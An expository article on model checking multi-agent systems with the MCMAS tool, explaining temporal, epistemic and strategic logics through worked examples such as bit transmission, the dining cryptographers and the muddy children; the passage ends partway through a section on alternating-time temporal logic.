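# Model checking multi-agent systems with the logic of knowledge, from MCMAS to neural agents

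## Background: agents, model checking and the logic of knowledge

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification, a formula that describes what the system should do. Engineers use it to check circuits, communication protocols, device drivers and other systems. Since the early 2000s, researchers based mainly at Imperial College London have developed MCMAS, a model checker for systems made up of several agents. Unlike ordinary specifications, those in MCMAS can cover what an agent knows and what a group of agents can bring about together. The same researchers later extended the approach to agents controlled by neural networks.

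*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) defines a multi-agent system as a distributed system whose components act autonomously to meet private and joint objectives. An agent in this broad sense can be a robot, but also the sending end of a communication protocol, which has one bit to deliver and a rule for when to stop sending it. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), the Imperial group that publishes the tool, uses a printer as an example in the user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*. An agent's local state is what it has access to at a given moment. The printer has a sensor for toner (high or low) and a sensor for paper (full or empty), so it has four possible local states. With two computers connected to it, the printer is already part of a multi-agent system, and we can ask whether two jobs can ever print at once and whether every job eventually prints.

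### Testing, proof and search

One way to answer is to run the system and watch. Edsger Dijkstra objected in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. Systems of agents seldom allow this. They keep running instead of stopping after one output, and the agents respond to one another in an order that varies from run to run, so a bug may appear only in an order that no tester happened to produce.

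In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that from the 1960s on researchers proved programs correct by hand, using axioms and rules of inference. This worked for small programs, although even a short one might need a long proof. Proofs for large programs were too hard to construct. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed model checking, which replaces the construction of a proof with a search by computer.

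The search works on a finite graph. Each node is a global state, which combines the local states of all the agents and their environment. An arrow leads from one state to another if the system can make that move in one step, and each state is labelled with the basic facts that are true there. A run of the system is an infinite path along the arrows. There may be infinitely many runs, but a complete check is possible because there are only finitely many states.

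To check whether the printer can ever jam, the algorithm first collects all states labelled "jam". It then repeatedly adds every state with an arrow into the collection, until a round adds nothing new. If the starting state is in the final collection, a jam is possible, and following the arrows forward gives a run that ends in one. This run is a counterexample to the specification that the printer never jams. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the value of counterexamples for debugging, and noted that some people use model checkers only to get them.

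For the branching-time logic CTL, which the next part introduces, checking a formula takes time proportional to the size of the graph and the length of the formula. But the graph can grow exponentially with the number of processes. If each of *n* processes has *m* states, the whole system may have *mⁿ*, so ten agents with ten local states each can produce ten billion global states. Clarke and colleagues estimated that plain enumeration could handle around a million. Much of the research since then has addressed this "state explosion", including work on the compact encodings of large sets of states that MCMAS relies on.

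### Formulas about time

Specifications for systems that never stop need a way to talk about time. Amir Pnueli suggested in 1977 that temporal logic, until then mostly a concern of logicians, could do the job for programs. It adds a handful of operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | X busy: at the next step the printer is busy |
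| F φ | eventually | F printed: sooner or later the job comes out |
| G φ | always | G ¬(job1 ∧ job2): the two jobs never print at the same moment |
| φ U ψ | until | queued U printed: the job stays in the queue until it comes out, and it does come out |
| A | on all paths | AF printed: the job comes out whichever way things go |
| E | on some path | EF jam: there is a way for things to go in which the paper jams |

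A path is the same as a run. Linear-time logic (LTL) uses only the first four operators and evaluates a formula along one run at a time; a system satisfies the formula if all of its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) evaluates formulas on the tree of possible futures from each state, and requires an A or an E directly before every temporal operator. These pairs can be nested, as in AG(queued → AF printed), which is true if, in every state the system can reach, a queued job is certain to be printed eventually.

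CTL and LTL can each express properties that the other cannot. The CTL formula AG EF ready means that the printer can return to "ready" from every state it reaches. No LTL formula has this meaning. To see why, imagine a printer that starts out ready, then switches off, and from then on may either stay off or become ready again. It satisfies AG EF ready, but in one of its runs it stays off forever. Now imagine a broken printer for which this is the only run. Any LTL formula true of the first printer is true of all its runs, so it is also true of the broken printer. But the broken printer can never return to "ready", so it does not satisfy AG EF ready. Conversely, CTL has no equivalent of the LTL formula FG ¬busy, which means that from some point on the printer is never busy again. MCMAS builds on CTL, but Clarke and colleagues describe a long debate over which style suits reasoning about programs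 better.

### What temporal logic leaves out

Suppose two parties must agree on a secret key without an eavesdropper on the line ever learning it. Temporal logic can describe which messages were sent and when, but it has no operator for learning. An engineer could try to list and forbid every combination of messages from which the key follows, but would then be doing the difficult part of the analysis by hand before running the checker. An operator for knowledge makes the requirement short to state. Lomuscio and colleagues express secrecy as the condition that no agent ever comes to know a given fact, and mutual authentication as the condition that one party knows that the other knows that they share a key.

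A second gap in temporal logic is that it cannot express what an agent can force. In a game, EF win is true if the player wins on some path, perhaps only because the opponent played badly, while AF win is true if the player wins on every path, however badly the player plays. Neither means that the player can force a win against any opposition. MCMAS has a separate family of operators, written ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩, to express what a group Γ can secure whatever the others do.

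### Knowledge as what an agent cannot tell apart

The account of knowledge used in this field comes from the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* appeared in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quotes his later statement of the idea, that knowledge divides the possible scenarios into those compatible with what a person knows and those incompatible with it. A person knows that it is raining if it is raining in every scenario they cannot rule out.

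A computer needs to be told which scenarios those are. In their 1995 book *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi popularised the use of the global states that the system can reach. An agent cannot tell two of these states apart if its local state is the same in both. So agent *i* knows φ, written K_i φ, when φ is true in every reachable global state in which *i* has the same local state as now. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, treats this as the key step, because the modeller no longer has to specify which states each agent can distinguish, as this follows from the description of the system.

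When the printer's toner sensor reads "low", the printer knows that the toner is low, since (if the sensor is reliable) the toner is low in every reachable state with that reading. It does not know whether somebody is about to send it a job, because this is true in some states with the same readings and false in others. But if the computers never send jobs while the toner is low, the printer knows from the toner sensor alone that no job is on its way. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on the rules of the whole system as well as on its own sensors.

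Agents can also know things about each other's knowledge. In Raimondi's example, a teenager, Alice, smokes in secret, and her father Bob sees her without her noticing. Both now know that Alice smokes, but Alice does not know that Bob knows. If Bob walks into her room while she is smoking, the fact becomes common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Many protocols depend on such differences in what agents know about each other's knowledge.

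Raimondi concedes that this notion of knowledge is demanding. An agent knows every logical truth, what it knows, what it does not know, and every consequence of its information, however hard that consequence is to compute. An eavesdropper who has seen a large number would "know" its prime factors, since the factors are the same in every state in which the number is the same. Ciphers that rely on the difficulty of factoring would then appear insecure, unless the modeller describes encrypted messages in a way that hides this arithmetic. The analyst ascribes knowledge to an agent based on what its local state rules out, so the agent need not reason or store the fact in a form it could report. Raimondi still considers the definition appropriate for many purposes, including security, and it is hard to think of a better one for a question such as "could anyone with this information work out who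 paid?"

### The tool and the group behind it

These logics were well developed in theory before much software existed for them. The 2015 paper dates the first open-source release of MCMAS to 2003, though Raimondi's column gives 2004. Lomuscio and Raimondi published the first tool paper, *MCMAS*, in 2006. They wrote it at University College London, and Lomuscio moved to Imperial the same year. In 2009 Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, two of them now at Imperial, presented a complete rebuild in another *MCMAS* paper and described the first version as a proof of concept.

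The 2006 and 2009 papers both test the tool on the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets a group at dinner find out whether one of them paid the bill without finding out which one. Checking the protocol for eight cryptographers took about eight hours in 2006, while checking it for ten took one second in 2009. Faster hardware and a new input language that allowed smaller models partly explain the difference, so the two times are not directly comparable, but Lomuscio and colleagues put the overall improvement at several orders of magnitude. The 2015 paper, again led from Imperial, describes version 1.2.2, which is faster still and treats strategies more carefully.

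Like MCMAS, MCK and VerICS checked formulas about knowledge, and MOCHA handled strategic ability. MCTK built on NuSMV, a standard temporal checker, by translating questions about knowledge into a form NuSMV could process. The MCMAS team suspected that adapting an existing checker might take more work than writing a new one, partly because the input languages of temporal checkers were not designed for describing agents with their own actions and private states. In 2009 they knew of no other tool that supported their full combination of time, knowledge, strategy and correct behaviour.

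Up to this point, every agent followed rules that somebody had written. The group's work on neural networks dates from 2017. *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio's outline of the research programme, places the verification of machine learning models between 2015 and 2020.

Much of that work concerns ReLU networks, which are neural networks built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 2 and −3 and constant 1, the inputs (2, 1) give 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the output is 2, while the inputs (1, 2) give 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, so the output is 0. Training sets the weights and constants, often many thousands of them, and nobody can work out the network's behaviour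 by reading them as one would read a program. However, once we fix which units output zero, the whole network is a linear function. A network with *k* units has at most 2^*k* such patterns, which is far too many to check one by one in a realistic network, but verification methods can exploit the fact that the number is finite.

The group changed its name from Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) to SAIL. A news item from October 2019, *Three new PhD students join the group!*, already uses "SAIL (formerly VAS)", but the department's list of research groups, on Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence* page, still uses the old name. As of December 2026, Lomuscio leads the lab, which takes on new PhD students every year. SAIL's *Projects* page lists four funded projects, all completed, the most recent in 2025. According to Lomuscio's outline, the current theme, since 2025, is the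 verification of multimodal and agentic AI, including models that connect vision and language to physical action.

MCMAS is still available, and SAIL features it on the lab's home page next to Venus and VeriNet, two verifiers for neural networks. The latest public release is 1.3.0, but the manual still describes 1.2.2, and the graphical interface requires Java 7, which came out in 2011. MCMAS looks like a stable research tool that gets little day-to-day maintenance. Newer ideas have mostly gone into separate experimental versions. SAIL's *Extensions for MCMAS* offers variants for richer logics of strategy, and SAIL's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers others for systems with no fixed limit on the number of agents.

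## Describing the agents and stating what they should know

To use MCMAS, an engineer writes a text file that describes every agent and lists the formulas to check. The file's language, ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), follows the mathematical definition of an interpreted system almost part by part, so the two are easiest to learn together.

### The parts of an interpreted system

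An interpreted system consists of a fixed number of agents and, alongside them, a special agent called the environment, which stands for whatever the agents share, such as a communication channel. In the definition that Lomuscio and colleagues use, each agent *i*, including the environment, has four components:

- *Lᵢ*, a finite set of local states
- *Actᵢ*, a finite set of actions
- *Pᵢ*, the agent's protocol, a function that maps each local state to the actions the agent may choose there (always at least one)
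- *τᵢ*, the local transition function, which takes the agent's current local state and the actions that all agents choose at this step, and returns the agent's next local state

The system as a whole also has a set *I* of initial global states and a labelling *h*, which specifies the basic facts that are true in each global state. "Protocol" here means one agent's rule for choosing actions. The term can be confusing because many of the systems people check with MCMAS are protocols in the ordinary sense of agreed ways of exchanging messages.

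All agents move at the same time. Each picks an action that its protocol permits, and the transition functions then compute each agent's next local state. Since *τᵢ* returns a single state, runs can differ only if they start in different initial states or if some agent chooses a different action. Agents can react to one another's actions but cannot access one another's local states.

These components determine a graph, the induced model. To build it, we start from the initial states and apply every permitted combination of actions until no new global states appear. The graph's nodes form the set *S* of reachable global states, and its arrows are the possible steps between them. Each agent *i* except the environment also has a relation ∼ᵢ, which holds between two reachable states exactly when *i* has the same local state in both. This relation groups together the reachable states that *i*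 cannot tell apart.

### A sender, a receiver and an unreliable channel

The standard example is the bit transmission protocol, from the book by Fagin and his co-authors. Sender has a bit, 0 or 1, to deliver to Receiver. The channel between them may lose a message in either direction at any step, but it never alters one. Sender therefore sends the bit at every step until an acknowledgement arrives. Receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, then sends an acknowledgement at every step.

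Most of an ISPL file consists of short sections, one for each component. For Sender they look like this:

| Component | ISPL section | Content for Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Local states | `Vars` | `bit`, with values b0 and b1, and `ack`, true or false; four local states in all |
| Actions | `Actions` | send 0, send 1, do nothing |
| Protocol | `Protocol` | send the bit while `ack` is false, do nothing once it is true |
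| Transition function | `Evolution` | `ack` becomes true when Receiver sends an acknowledgement and the channel lets it through |
| Initial states | `InitStates` | either value of `bit`, with `ack` false |
| Labelling | `Evaluation` | the fact `bit0` is true when `bit` is b0, the fact `recack` when `ack` is true |

The last two sections appear once for the whole system. The notation is close to ordinary programming. For example, the protocol line `ack=true : {nothing}` means that doing nothing is the only permitted action once the acknowledgement has been received. If no line of the `Evolution` section applies, the agent's local state does not change.

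Receiver has a single variable with the values empty, r0 and r1. The environment represents the channel. At each step it carries messages from Sender only (S), from Receiver only (R), both ways (SR) or not at all (none), and it stores this choice in its own local state. Its protocol permits all four actions in every state, which makes the channel unreliable.

Sender has four local states, Receiver three and the channel four, which makes 48 combinations. SAIL's manual shows MCMAS reporting that only 18 of them are reachable. If we leave the channel aside, six states remain:

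| State | Sender's bit | `ack` | Receiver | Possible channel states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start-0 | 0 | false | empty | none, R |
| got-0 | 0 | false | r0 | none, S, SR |
| done-0 | 0 | true | r0 | all four |
| start-1 | 1 | false | empty | none, R |
| got-1 | 1 | false | r1 | none, S, SR |
| done-1 | 1 | true | r1 | all four |

The table has no state in which Sender has an acknowledgement while Receiver is still empty, and none in which Receiver holds the wrong bit, because such states are unreachable. The agents' knowledge depends on these missing states. An agent knows a fact when every state that would make it false is either unreachable or looks different to the agent from the current one.

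The description so far allows the channel to choose "none" forever, in which case the system never leaves start-0 or start-1. The file rules this out with a fairness condition, a formula that must be true infinitely often on every run considered. Here the condition is that the channel is in state SR. The formula AF K_Sender(K_Receiver bit0 ∨ K_Receiver bit1), which means that Sender eventually knows that Receiver knows the bit, is true with this condition but becomes false if we delete it. A formula about what follows once an acknowledgement has arrived is true either way, because it doesn't require one to arrive.

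### What one agent knows and what a group knows

MCMAS has one operator for the knowledge of a single agent and three for the knowledge of a group Γ. All of them use the relations ∼ᵢ. At a reachable state *s*:

- K_i φ (agent *i* knows φ) is true if φ is true in every reachable state *s′* with *s* ∼ᵢ *s′*.
- E_Γ φ (everyone in Γ knows φ) is true if φ is true in every reachable state that at least one member of Γ cannot tell apart from *s*.
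- D_Γ φ (φ is distributed knowledge in Γ) is true if φ is true in every reachable state that no member of Γ can tell apart from *s*.
- C_Γ φ (φ is common knowledge in Γ) is true if φ is true in every state at the end of a finite chain that starts at *s*, where each link joins two states that some member of Γ cannot tell apart.

ISPL has operators for what one agent knows (`K`), what everyone in a group knows (`GK`), distributed knowledge (`DK`) and common knowledge (`GCK`). Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. In the state got-0, the bit has arrived but the acknowledgement has not. Receiver knows that the bit has arrived, and Sender knows that the acknowledgement has not, but neither knows both facts. Their conjunction is distributed knowledge because got-0 is the only state that matches both agents' local states.

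We can check by hand the two formulas that Lomuscio and colleagues give for this protocol. The first is AG((recack ∧ bit0) → K_Sender K_Receiver bit0). Its condition, recack ∧ bit0, holds only in done-0. Sender's local state there (bit 0, acknowledgement received) occurs in none of the other five states, so Sender knows everything that is true in done-0. Receiver's local state there is r0, which also occurs in got-0. The bit is 0 in both states, so Receiver knows that it is 0. Sender therefore knows that Receiver knows this, and the formula is true.

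The second formula, AG((recack ∧ bit0) → C bit0), replaces the two K operators with common knowledge between Sender and Receiver. It is false because a chain of three links connects done-0 to start-1, where the bit is 1. Receiver cannot tell done-0 from got-0, because it never finds out whether its acknowledgement got through. Sender cannot tell got-0 from start-0, because without an acknowledgement it does not know whether the bit arrived. Receiver cannot tell start-0 from start-1, because it has received nothing in either. Since the chain needs all three links, it is still true in done-0 that everyone knows that everyone knows the bit, but adding another "everyone knows" makes the statement false. The fairness condition does not change the result, because every one of the 18 states lies on some run that satisfies it.

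A longer exchange, with Sender acknowledging the acknowledgement and so on, would not fix this. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that if messages can always fail to arrive and the agents share no other way of finding out, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. Their proof removes the messages one at a time, starting from the last. Some agent in the group other than the last message's recipient cannot tell whether it arrived, so this agent's history is the same either way. If even one member of the group has the same history in two situations, the same things are common knowledge in both. The last message therefore made no difference to what was common knowledge, and the same reasoning applies to the one before it, down to a run in which no agent receives a message.

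This affects coordination in practice. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger who may be captured. Halpern and Moses show that whenever generals who follow a correct plan attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. So under any correct plan they never attack, even if every messenger gets through. Many practical systems can attain weaker states of knowledge, including some that are enough for agents to act within a bounded time of each other. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different notion of common knowledge, which can arise in changing situations where the traditional one does not.

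Finite levels of "everyone knows" can matter too, as in the puzzle of the muddy children. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that it is muddy. If two children are muddy, everyone already knows what the father announces. But each muddy child thinks it might be clean itself, in which case the other muddy child would see no mud, so not everyone knows that everyone knows. The announcement makes the fact common knowledge, and when nobody answers the first question, both muddy children can work out that they are muddy and say so when he asks again. They could not work this out if the father had told each child in private.

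### Patterns for specifications

These operators can express common requirements in short, fairly standard forms. In the table, *e* is an eavesdropper, *a* and *b* are the parties to a protocol, *d* is a fault monitor, and did_i means that agent *i* performs the action in question at some point in the run.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of a bit | AG(¬K_e bit0 ∧ ¬K_e bit1) | the eavesdropper never knows the bit |
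| Authentication | AG(finished_a → K_a K_b shared) | once *a* has finished, *a* knows that *b* knows that they share the key |
| Diagnosis | AG(fault → AF K_d occurred) | after a fault, the monitor sooner or later knows that there was one |
| Minimal anonymity | AG ¬K_j did_i | *j* never knows that *i* did it |
| Anonymity within a set *A* | AG(did_i → ¬K_j ¬did_k), for every *k* in *A* | if *i* did it, *j* cannot rule out anyone in *A* |

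The secrecy formula has two parts because an eavesdropper who knows that the bit is not 0 knows that it is 1. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats secrecy as the requirement that an observer never knows that a secret event has happened, and points out that the observer may still sometimes know that it has not. This may be acceptable for an event, but it would reveal the value of a bit.

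Unlike secrecy, diagnosis requires the observer to find out about a hidden event. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer sees a constant signal that switches permanently to a different one shortly after a hidden error, so the observer then knows about the error. In a second system, the signal stays the same after the error, so no observer can ever know. In a third, the signal changes after every error, but possibly after a very long delay. This system satisfies the diagnosis formula, although it cannot guarantee detection by any fixed deadline. Bollig writes these requirements with an operator for "at some time in the past", which ISPL lacks. A modeller who uses MCMAS therefore has to add a variable that turns true when the event happens and stays true, and must keep it out of the observer's local state.

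The authentication pattern has the same form as the true formula about Sender and Receiver. Lomuscio and colleagues describe a compiler that translates security protocols from a public collection, along with each protocol's stated goals, into ISPL files with formulas about knowledge. With MCMAS, they confirmed known bugs in some of the key establishment protocols and verified that others were correct. When a formula was false, the counterexample showed how to carry out the attack. The approach also works outside security. In a model of a software procurement contract with about a million reachable states, they verified that as long as the client has not breached the contract, the client knows that either the system is installed correctly or some third party will face a penalty.

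The two anonymity patterns come from Halpern and O'Neill's *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*. Minimal anonymity is very weak, since *j* may have narrowed the suspects down to two. Anonymity within a set is stronger, and it is total when the set contains everyone except the observer. But even total anonymity only concerns what is possible. Halpern and O'Neill imagine a system of 102 agents in which the observer gives a probability of 0.99 to one agent and 0.0001 to each of the others. The formula is true because all of these agents remain possible culprits, even though the observer strongly suspects one of them. Halpern and O'Neill therefore add probabilities to the logic and require, for example, that the observer's probability for the real culprit stay below some limit.

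MCMAS has no such operator, but Raimondi describes an extension by Chen and colleagues that counts states instead. It can express that a fact is true in fewer than 5% of the states an agent cannot tell apart. Chen and colleagues use it to look for situations in which an aircraft is stalling but the pilot has almost no reason to think so. Counting amounts to treating all these states as equally likely, which is a strong assumption for most systems.

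### The dining cryptographers

David Chaum published the best-known test case for anonymity in 1988. Three cryptographers sit down to dinner, and the waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of them or their employer, the US National Security Agency. They want to know whether the agency paid, but if one of them did, the other two should not find out who.

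Each neighbouring pair flips a coin that only the two of them can see, so every cryptographer sees two coins. Each cryptographer then announces whether their two coins came up the same or different, except that one who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid, and an even number means that the employer did. If everyone tells the truth, the number is even because each coin is compared exactly twice, and one false announcement makes it odd.

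Suppose cryptographer 2 paid. The coin between 1 and 2 shows heads, the one between 2 and 3 tails, and the one between 3 and 1 heads.

| Cryptographer | Coins in view | Truth | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads, heads | same | "same" |
| 2 (payer) | heads, tails | different | "same" |
| 3 | tails, heads | different | "different" |

Only one cryptographer announced "different", so everyone can conclude that a cryptographer paid. Cryptographer 1 did not pay, and whether 2 or 3 paid depends on the one coin that 1 cannot see. If it shows tails, 2's announcement was false, so 2 paid. If it shows heads, 3's announcement was false, so 3 paid. Both situations are reachable, and everything that 1 has seen and heard is the same in both. So 1 knows that one of the other two paid but does not know which.

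The specification for cryptographer 1 puts this into a formula. Here "announced" means that all three have spoken, and paid1, paid2 and paid3 are true if the respective cryptographer paid:

AG( (announced ∧ ¬paid1) → ( K₁(¬paid1 ∧ ¬paid2 ∧ ¬paid3) ∨ ( K₁(paid2 ∨ paid3) ∧ ¬K₁ paid2 ∧ ¬K₁ paid3 ) ) )

In words, if cryptographer 1 did not pay, then after the announcements cryptographer 1 knows either that no cryptographer paid, or that one of the others paid but not which one. Temporal logic alone can express that the number of "different" announcements is odd whenever a cryptographer paid. It cannot express that cryptographer 1 doesn't know who paid, which is the purpose of the protocol.

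Lomuscio and colleagues extend the formula to larger groups by adding a ¬K₁ part for each further cryptographer. With three people, the formula amounts to anonymity within the set of the other two, but with fifty it is considerably weaker, because it would still be true if cryptographer 1 had narrowed the suspects from forty-nine to two. Ruling this out requires Halpern and O'Neill's pattern, in which cryptographer 1 cannot exclude any of the others.

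The formula also leaves out collusion. If cryptographers 1 and 3 tell each other that they did not pay, together they know that 2 did, so D_{1,3} paid2 is true in the notation above. This is unavoidable with three diners, but in a larger group it makes sense to check the D operator for every coalition that might form.

### Whether agents remember

MCMAS uses an observational definition of K, in which an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state. Agents can therefore forget, because an agent that reaches the same local state through two different histories can no longer tell which of them took place. The alternative is perfect recall, where the agent's local state encodes everything it has observed so far. Halpern and Moses call this the complete-history interpretation. At four o'clock, an agent with perfect recall may no longer know that it is three, but it still knows that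 it once knew this.

How much an agent remembers can decide whether a security property holds in the model. Suppose a device sends a random bit over a line and one step later sends the secret bit, flipped if the random bit was 1. An eavesdropper who remembers both messages can work out the secret. If the eavesdropper's local state contains only the latest message, each message is compatible with both values of the secret. The secrecy formula is then true in the model, although a real attacker could break the scheme by recording both messages.

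The error goes in one direction only. Halpern and Moses note that an agent with its complete history knows at least as many basic facts as it would if its knowledge were based on its observations in any other way. So if MCMAS verifies that Sender knows that Receiver knows the bit, the same is true of agents with better memories. A result that an agent does *not* know something carries over only if the agent's local state already contains everything it could have kept.

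Perfect recall makes model checking much harder, though it would seem the safest assumption. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* points out that it generally requires an unbounded number of local states, since an agent may have infinitely many distinct histories. Checking an ordinary LTL formula takes memory at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Bollig writes that adding knowledge and perfect recall makes the problem non-elementary in general, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. If the formulas also cover strategies, perfect recall makes the problem undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it in every case. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) contrasts this with agents that have incomplete information and no memory, for which the problem remains decidable. Adding observational knowledge to CTL does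 not increase the theoretical complexity of checking it. MCK, the rival tool that offers perfect recall, supported it for only one agent at the time of the 2015 comparison.

In practice, modellers write the memory that matters into the local state by hand. In the muddy children puzzle, the children need to remember how many times everyone has answered "no", so a round counter is enough. Storing the last two messages would be enough for the eavesdropper on the line. With more general memories, the number of local states grows quickly. An agent that sees one of four signals at each step and stores the last ten has 4¹⁰ local states, more than a million.

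### How a variable changes what an agent knows

The local states determine the relation ∼ᵢ, so where a variable is put affects what the agents know. MCMAS does not warn about this, because the file is valid wherever the variable goes.

In the bit transmission protocol, neither agent can see the state of the channel. ISPL lets an agent read a variable of the environment if the modeller names it in the agent's `Lobsvars` line, and the variable then counts as part of that agent's local state. Suppose we add this line for Sender and change nothing else. When the channel carries the bit, Sender sees S or SR and immediately knows that Receiver has it, without an acknowledgement. If the channel carries nothing at the next step, Sender sees "none", as it did at the start, and no longer knows that Receiver has the bit. Receiver still has it, and only what Sender currently sees has changed.

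Moving the variable to the section `Obsvars` makes it visible to all agents. As soon as the channel carries the bit, the bit's value becomes common knowledge, because both agents see the channel state and each knows that the other sees it. This is consistent with Halpern and Moses's theorem, which assumes that the agents cannot observe whether messages arrive. A modeller who makes the channel public, perhaps just to shorten the file, removes the problem that the protocol is meant to solve.

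Leaving out information that an agent has can be more dangerous, because it can make a protocol look safer than it is. In the manual's model of the dining cryptographers, each cryptographer stores whether they paid, the two coins they see and whether these match. They can also read a public variable that records whether the number of "different" announcements was odd or even, but they do not store who announced what. This omission is harmless for Chaum's protocol, because the individual announcements reveal nothing more about who paid. It would matter in a faulty version where every coin always lands heads and everyone knows it. Cryptographers who had not paid would always announce "same", so anyone who announced "different" would be revealed as the payer. But if the coins were fixed this way in the manual's model, cryptographer 1 would see only two heads and the word "odd", and could not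 tell whether 2 or 3 had paid. The anonymity formula would therefore be true in the model even though the protocol did not hide the payer.

Knowledge can also change because the set of reachable states changes. ISPL has two ways of reading the `Evolution` section, and the modeller selects one with a line at the top of the file. Under the default, only one line of an agent's `Evolution` section takes effect at each step. Under the alternative, lines that update different variables take effect together. In the manual's example of a three-variable agent, the same state has three possible successors under the default and one under the alternative, and the formula to check is true under the default and false under the alternative. A modeller who picks the wrong reading may rule out states that an agent ought to consider possible, or add states that can never occur.

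### Knowledge that no agent has worked out

The main objection to this approach is that the analyst ascribes knowledge to the agent, and nothing inside the agent needs to correspond to K_i φ. Halpern and Moses state this openly and give an extreme example, in which agents cannot tell any two situations apart, as if each had a single local state that never changed. Under the definition, every fact that is true throughout the system is common knowledge among these agents, so even a stone modelled as an agent would know all such facts.

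A related problem is logical omniscience, which means that agents know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. If φ is true in every state the agent considers possible, so is everything that follows from φ, however long the derivation. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, list cases where this matters, including attackers who cannot factor large numbers and players for whom the best strategy in a game is too hard to compute.

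Researchers in distributed computing reply that they use "knows" to describe the information available to a component, not its reasoning. They use the word because designers already talk this way. Halpern and Moses quote an argument of this kind: once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived and can safely discard the packet. A formula about knowledge states this step directly, whereas conventional proofs of correctness obscure it with combinatorial detail.

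The reply works well for negative results. The two generals cannot coordinate even with complete histories and unlimited powers of reasoning, so real agents in their position cannot either. Similarly, if an eavesdropper with unlimited powers of reasoning, whose local state contains everything it has seen, does not know the secret, no weaker eavesdropper does. The reply also works for simple protocols such as bit transmission, where Sender can use its knowledge by testing one variable.

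The reply is less convincing for positive results. An agent may know φ in this sense without being able to find out φ in a reasonable time. Halpern and Pucella cite a result by Moses and Tuttle that in some distributed problems, the knowledge needed for acting optimally cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP. Halpern and Moses concede that where knowledge is supposed to match what processors can actually do, the definition often has to account for their computing power. K_i φ also does not guarantee that the agent acts on φ, since protocols in ISPL refer to local states and never to knowledge. If K_car danger is true, the car's sensors have ruled out every safe state, but the program may still ignore the reading. To check that the car eventually brakes, an engineer needs a separate formula, such as AG(K_car danger → AF braking).

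The reply also doesn't help with ciphers that rely on hard computation, since an omniscient eavesdropper still breaks them. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to weaken the definition. The first simply lists the formulas an agent knows in each state. The second requires that the agent also be aware of a formula in order to know it. The third gives the agent an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and counts only the "yes" answers as knowledge. The fourth lets the agent consider logically impossible situations possible, such as one in which a number has the wrong factors. In their most general form, all four remove omniscience but leave no law specific to knowledge, so an agent may know "p and q" without knowing p.

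The algorithmic version suits security best, because the modeller can use the algorithm to describe exactly what an attacker can compute. MCMAS has no operator for any of the four versions. All four also require the modeller to specify what each agent can work out, whereas the definition by local states needs only a description of how the system runs.

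## Stating what agents can bring about

Many requirements concern what agents can do. For example, an attacker must not be able to open a safe, or two robots must be able to keep a corridor clear whatever a third does. Users of MCMAS write such requirements with the operator ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩. Its meaning depends on whether agents may act on information they do not have, which MCMAS allows by default.

### Alternating-time temporal logic

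The operator comes from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997. ATL keeps the temporal operators of CTL but puts a group of agents where CTL has an A or an E. Lomuscio and colleagues call its combination with the knowledge operators ATLK. In its grammar, *p* is a basic fact, *i* an agent other than the environment, Γ any group of agents and Δ any non-empty group:

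φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(φ U φ) | K_i φ | E_Δ φ | D_Δ φ | C_Δ φ

The three strategic forms have these meanings:

- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ: the agents in Γ can make φ true at the next step.
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G φ: they can keep φ true forever.
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(φ U ψ): they can make ψ true sooner or later and keep φ true until then.

"Eventually" is an abbreviation: ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ stands for ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(true U φ). In each case, "can" means that Γ has a strategy, a rule for choosing actions, that produces the result on every run in which Γ follows it, whatever the other agents do within their protocols.

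The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ can be false even when the other agents cannot prevent φ. Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ann cannot force the coins to match, because Ben might show the other side, and Ben cannot force a mismatch, because Ann might show the same side. So ⟨⟨{Ann}⟩⟩X match and ⟨⟨{Ben}⟩⟩X ¬match are both false.

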